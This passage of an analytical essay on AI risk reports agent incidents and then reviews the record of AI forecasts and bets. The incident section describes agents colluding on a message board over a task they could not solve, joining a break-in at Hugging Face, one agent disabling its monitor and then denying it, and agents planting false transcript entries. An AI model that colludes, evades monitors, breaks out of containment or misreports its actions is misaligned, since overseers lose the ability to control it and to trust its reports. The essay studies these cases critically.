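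The July incident shows a different weakness in the remedy. The agent that started the message board had worked out that it couldn't solve its task legitimately. It had the self-knowledge Bundy asked for, but it asked other agents for help instead of the people running the test. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way out of impossible tasks among the causes. A system that knows its limits protects people only if it also reports them truthfully, and the agent that removed its monitor in October denied doing so.

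A truthful warning helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff had warnings in May and June. Tesla's cars also warned inattentive drivers, and in December 2023 the company strengthened those warnings in about two million cars with a software update. The regulator opened a new inquiry a few months later, partly because at least 20 cars with the update had crashed. The stronger warnings may still have prevented other crashes.

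After the October cases, OpenAI began to strengthen an automatic reviewer so that it could stop an agent from disabling a monitor. This is a more modest idea than Bundy's, and probably more reliable, because a safeguard outside the agent doesn't depend on what the agent knows or reports about itself. But the reviewer is also an AI system with its own limits.

### What the records leave out

A list of incidents doesn't show how often they happen, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. The rate can also vary greatly with the choice of denominator. OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents in the July test, and 1,200 of them, or at most 6%, used the message board. That figure gives some indication of how likely an agent is to find such an opportunity. Among agents already active on the board during the attack, more than 90% took part, which gives some indication of what agents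 do after finding one.

Unlike incident reports, planned tests can measure how often unsanctioned actions occur, because the total number of runs is known. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8% of runs. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from about 5% to 14%. That rate applies only to those conditions, and most people never give an agent work like the test tasks.

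The public record is also incomplete. California's complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, when it had published only 27 cases. Those 80 cases are not 80 successful attacks, and the state has an interest in making the number sound alarming. But if the figure is right, the published cases were only about a third of the total. A company that searches harder for incidents and discloses more of them will also appear more dangerous. An increase in reports during 2026 could therefore reflect more incidents, more searching or more pressure to disclose.

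Some of the evidence is unreliable. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries that agents had made deliberately. The faked entries in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) are all easy to spot, but a well-made fake would be hard to find. Labels can also mislead. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, has an AI-generated summary that attributes the break-in to a "malfunction". Someone counting malfunctions in that database would therefore treat the most capable attack of the year as evidence that AI is incompetent.

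The August investigation did not examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants outsiders to answer both questions, The Decoder reports. In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organizations, including METR and Transluce, deeper access to its models and records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

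The absence of a catastrophe from recorded incidents rules out only quite large risks. Suppose that each of 80 losses of control had the same independent chance of ending in catastrophe. Even if that chance were 3.7%, there would be a 5% probability of seeing no catastrophe in the 80. If the chance were only 1 in 1,000, another 80 incidents would bring an 8% risk of at least one catastrophe.

Bundy could object that the true chance was zero, because an agent looking for clues about a test has no way to end civilization. We can't refute him from the record, which doesn't show what the same agents would do with better access or a more dangerous goal. One of the August investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a prediction about later systems, so the evidence for it has to come from their abilities and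 training as well as from what happened in July.

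## Forecasts, and the evidence forecasters say would move them

People have been publishing predictions about when AI will reach particular milestones for nearly seventy years, long enough to check how accurate enthusiasts and sceptics have been. Some forecasters have also stated in advance what would change their minds.

### Simon's four predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known predictions in a 1957 talk based on his work with Allen Newell. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He was more specific about the next ten years. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes his four predictions:

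| Simon's prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, thirty years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem since the 1930s, but people had proposed it |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | In 1997 an audience mistook a piece by David Cope's program for Bach, but critics disagreed about its value |
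| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | Never true of most theories |

Eight years after the talk, Dreyfus found little progress towards any of this. Simon and Newell's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Dreyfus traced a geometry program's proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. A reviewer had praised the program for finding it, saying the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed it. In 1968 the strongest chess programs still played well below master level, according to AGIRecord's web page on the prediction, *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*.

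Simon based his forecast partly on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Bundy's teaching pages at Edinburgh quoted the predictions, according to *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at the time that it was irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words, but Simon and Newell stood by their claims, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein.

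Four decades later, in an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That assessment is generous, since none of them came true on time. But anyone who said in 1957 that a computer would never beat the world chess champion was more wrong than Simon.

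Simon's larger claim did worse than his prediction about chess. He had expected that as machines succeeded at hard problems, the range of problems they could handle would widen rapidly, but for forty years it did not. The computer that finally became chess champion could do nothing except play chess.

### What a record of failures can support

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions differed little between experts and non-experts, or between those that had already failed and those whose dates had not yet passed.

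If forecasters say "about twenty years" in every decade, we learn very little from their answer about the state of the technology. AGI could still be near, since a forecaster who knows nothing can guess too late as well as too early.

The record is also lopsided, because until AGI arrives, every prediction of it that we can check is a failure. If twenty people had each predicted a different year for AGI, at five-year intervals from 1967 to 2062, twelve of them would have failed by late 2026 and none would have succeeded. This would be true whether AGI arrives in 2032, exactly as one of them predicted, or in 2100.

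### How the sceptics have done

Bundy's forecast that AGI "still looks distant" gives no date, so it can't be proved wrong. If he meant more than ten years away, the forecast could be checked in 2027, but only if everyone agreed on what AGI is. He was wrong within nine years by the standard that Chen and his colleagues use in *Nature*.

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, took more of a risk by publishing a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that they had held up pretty well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

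In mid-2026, Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* gave early verdicts on seven predictions and judged six of them correct. One was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of America's 100 biggest cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so this prediction looks likely to hold. Another was that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. Brooks says nobody has yet reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one of these tasks.

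Other entries show how much leeway forecasters have when they grade their own predictions. Brooks predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts LLMs as fulfilling that prediction, though he admits that he had no idea they would be the big thing and was lucky with the date. But LLMs are deep neural networks, so it is hard to see how they are beyond deep learning.

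Brooks also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that lets passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Many of Waymo's passengers would say they already use one. Brooks replies that this isn't what the industry promised in 2018, because remote staff guide the cars when they can't handle a situation and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. That is a fair description of Waymo, but a forecast is hard to prove wrong if the forecaster can decide afterwards what its words meant.

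A prediction that something won't happen before 2028 is also correct if it never happens, so this kind of scorecard favours pessimists. But Brooks also predicted that some things would happen by a certain date, and he was wrong about at least one, that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026.

Brooks thinks many forecasters go wrong by assuming that research, hype, deployment and economic change all move at the same speed. The rest of the record supports him, since sceptics have forecast progress in robots and driverless taxis well, while panels of forecasters have badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests.

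The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, asked a panel of experts to forecast the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Their median forecast was 14%, but models reached 33%. In an FRI tournament in 2022, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave it a 2.3% chance. Models from two laboratories reached that standard in July 2025.

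### Why forecasts of AGI are decades apart

Much of the spread in current forecasts comes from the wording of the question:

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047; 2042 in a later round |
| The same survey | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
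| FRI's experts, spring 2026 | AI outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a set of tests that includes a Turing test, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "general" system passes a harder set that includes a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |

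AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The answers should therefore have been close, but they were 69 years apart. This gap suggests that such forecasts are only loosely based on what the respondents know. It is also far larger than the five years by which the date for tasks moved between rounds of the survey.

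FRI's 2050 date is the experts' median on the assumption that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% some years later. The superforecasters' date, on the same assumption, was 2047.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, settles its questions about general AI with tests rather than a panel's opinion. This makes the questions easier to judge, but a system could pass every test without being able to do most jobs, and one that can do most jobs might still fail the test of building a model car. The AI Futures Project, known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone, an AI that can do all the programming at a leading AI company. Its forecasts rely heavily on the growth of time horizons, so the doubts about judgment and reliability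 that apply to that trend also apply to the forecasts.

FRI's panel and Metaculus users made these forecasts before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out. Forecasters who have underestimated test scores may well move to earlier dates, though the results on paid work give them less reason to.

### An attempt to find what would change minds

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI endangers humanity, and paid them to work out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and later in a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

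Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI, recruited through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, compared with 31 hours for the typical concerned participant.

Each of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The other side's arguments had little to do with even these small changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still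 disagreed.

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. Assuming a catastrophe would require such AI, the sceptics put the chance of it leading to one at roughly 1 in 750, and the concerned group put it at nearly 1 in 4. They disagreed about how likely AGI was to threaten humanity, and Bundy's argument about narrow successes would not have changed that disagreement.

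The definition of catastrophe also contributed to their disagreement. It covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A world in which machines kept people comfortable but powerless would not count. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery, the sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

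### The questions that mattered to them

Participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that time would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. A participant gave the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened, and the remaining figure follows by arithmetic. In one illustration, Alice puts catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, in which case she would go up to 28%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate has to be

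(20% − 0.35 × 28%) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 15.7%.

A good crux is therefore one that might well happen and would matter if it did. These are some of the median answers:

| By 2030 | Sceptics: chance of this | Sceptics: risk if so | Concerned: chance of this | Concerned: risk if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
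| The typical superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

The most informative question for each group is whether people like themselves will change their minds. They might be deferring to their peers, or sensibly allowing for evidence nobody can foresee. Either way, news that changed one group's forecasts could leave the other's unchanged. If the safety researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's forecast would fall to 6% and the typical sceptic's wouldn't change.

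The METR question would narrow the gap between the groups the most, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 percentage points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If METR did not find them, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The average of these two gaps, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is only about one point smaller than the original gap.

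Some of the concerned participants said they would worry less if evaluators caught such abilities by 2030, because it would show that testing worked.

The sceptics' low starting point limits how far they can expect to move. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that it will end up above 1%, since a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. So a sceptic who expects small changes isn't necessarily being stubborn.

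Progress at coding or mathematics would barely affect either group's view of the danger. The sceptics gave AI a higher chance of solving novel mathematics problems than the concerned group did, but saw almost no risk in it. The successes that Abramson and Bundy argued over may bear on when AGI comes, but these 22 people thought such successes had little to do with whether AGI would be catastrophic.

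The break-in at Hugging Face is relevant to the METR question but does not settle it, because the investigators did not conclude that the agents could support themselves outside a controlled setting or avoid being switched off.

A reader commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought that a long argument is probably not a good one if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. This has some force, but superforecasters mostly earned their reputations on questions about politics and economics that resolve within a year or so, and their 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad suggests that the skill doesn't fully carry over to AI. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because all the precedents are against the prediction.

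The project had 22 participants, all recruited because they disagreed, so the medians are weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The project is more useful as evidence of why the disagreement lasts.

### Bets

A bet makes people agree on a forecast's wording in advance, which addresses the main weakness of Brooks's scorecard. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, has offered several. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong about*, challenged Musk after he said he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of*, reports that he proposed a bet against that too, and that an investor offered to raise it to $10 million. Musk's date passed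 with GPT-5 still well short of AGI on the scale of Hendrycks and his colleagues, so his guess was wrong, as other enthusiasts' forecasts have been.

Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years there, did accept a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

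- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without inventions
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
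- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The books, screenplays and discoveries must come with little or no human help. Ten entirely separate systems would not count, which rules out a crude version of Bundy's Big Switch. Developers may still tailor a system to a task to some degree. The judges can also count a task as done if nobody has done it but it is feasible with modest resources, say $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

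If AI does everything on the list except the books, screenplays and discoveries, it will have done seven tasks, one too few for Marcus to lose the bet. He loses only if AI also manages at least one of those three, which very few people ever do, and a commenter below the terms said he had got a good deal for that reason. Failing at all three tasks would be weak evidence against AGI by the usual definitions, since most people would fail too.

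Brundage has staked $20,000 against $2,000 from Marcus. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks he has more than a 91% chance of winning, and for Marcus only if he thinks Brundage's chance is lower than that. But both men have promised to give their stakes to charity whoever wins, and the winner only gets to pick the charity, so the odds only roughly indicate what either man believes.

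The bet is still open, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide. In an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, from January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On related questions, they were almost certain that AI would handle the novels before 2030, and 90% sure that it would handle the proofs. Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that the video-game task is achievable too. People have not agreed on how to judge whether a screenplay is of Oscar calibre.

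Other proposals use economic measures instead of tests. *zeshen's Shortform* lists thresholds measured from February 2026, such as whether American graduates still earn at least 30% more than people who only finished high school. zeshen expects models to beat benchmarks faster than even the biggest optimists expect, but, leaving misuse aside, expects no intelligence explosion that threatens humanity within ten years. Wages and employment are harder to game than a benchmark, but a recession or a change in the law can also affect them.

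They also measure how much AI is used, not what it can do. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work* discusses a forecast that gives a 25% chance of such an AI existing by 2027 and expects it to be doing half of all knowledge jobs within ten years of arriving. The commenter reasons that employment should then start to collapse in 2027 or 2028, at about 5% of jobs a year, and offers to bet on it. But new technologies usually spread slowly at first and faster later, so steady employment in 2028 would be weak evidence that the AI had not arrived.

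### Observations that should count

The table gives two observations for each step of the 2017 dispute. If an entry names no one, nobody seems to have committed to that test in advance, and the entry only describes what should change a forecaster's mind if they reason consistently. The figures for the step from AGI to catastrophe show how little even an agreed test might change people's minds.

| Step | Its proponents should count this against it | Its critics should count this in its favour |
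|---|---|---|
| From one task to other tasks | New models keep failing at kinds of task their developers could not prepare for, while scoring near the maximum on familiar ones | A single model learns a secret kind of task as efficiently as people do (Chollet's standard) |
| From many successes to AGI soon | AI can do fewer than eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 (Brundage's side of the bet) | AI can do eight or more, which Marcus and Brundage agree would be strong evidence of generality |
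| From AGI to a threat to humanity | By the end of 2030 no evaluator has found that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown; the concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues would go from 25% to 23% | An evaluator finds all three abilities; the sceptics would go from 0.1% to 1% |
| From pervasive AI short of AGI to a threat to humanity | AI does much of the economy's work for many years, and people keep their share of income and can still change policy by voting | Labour's share of income falls steadily and elections stop changing what governments do (indicators from Kulveit and colleagues) |
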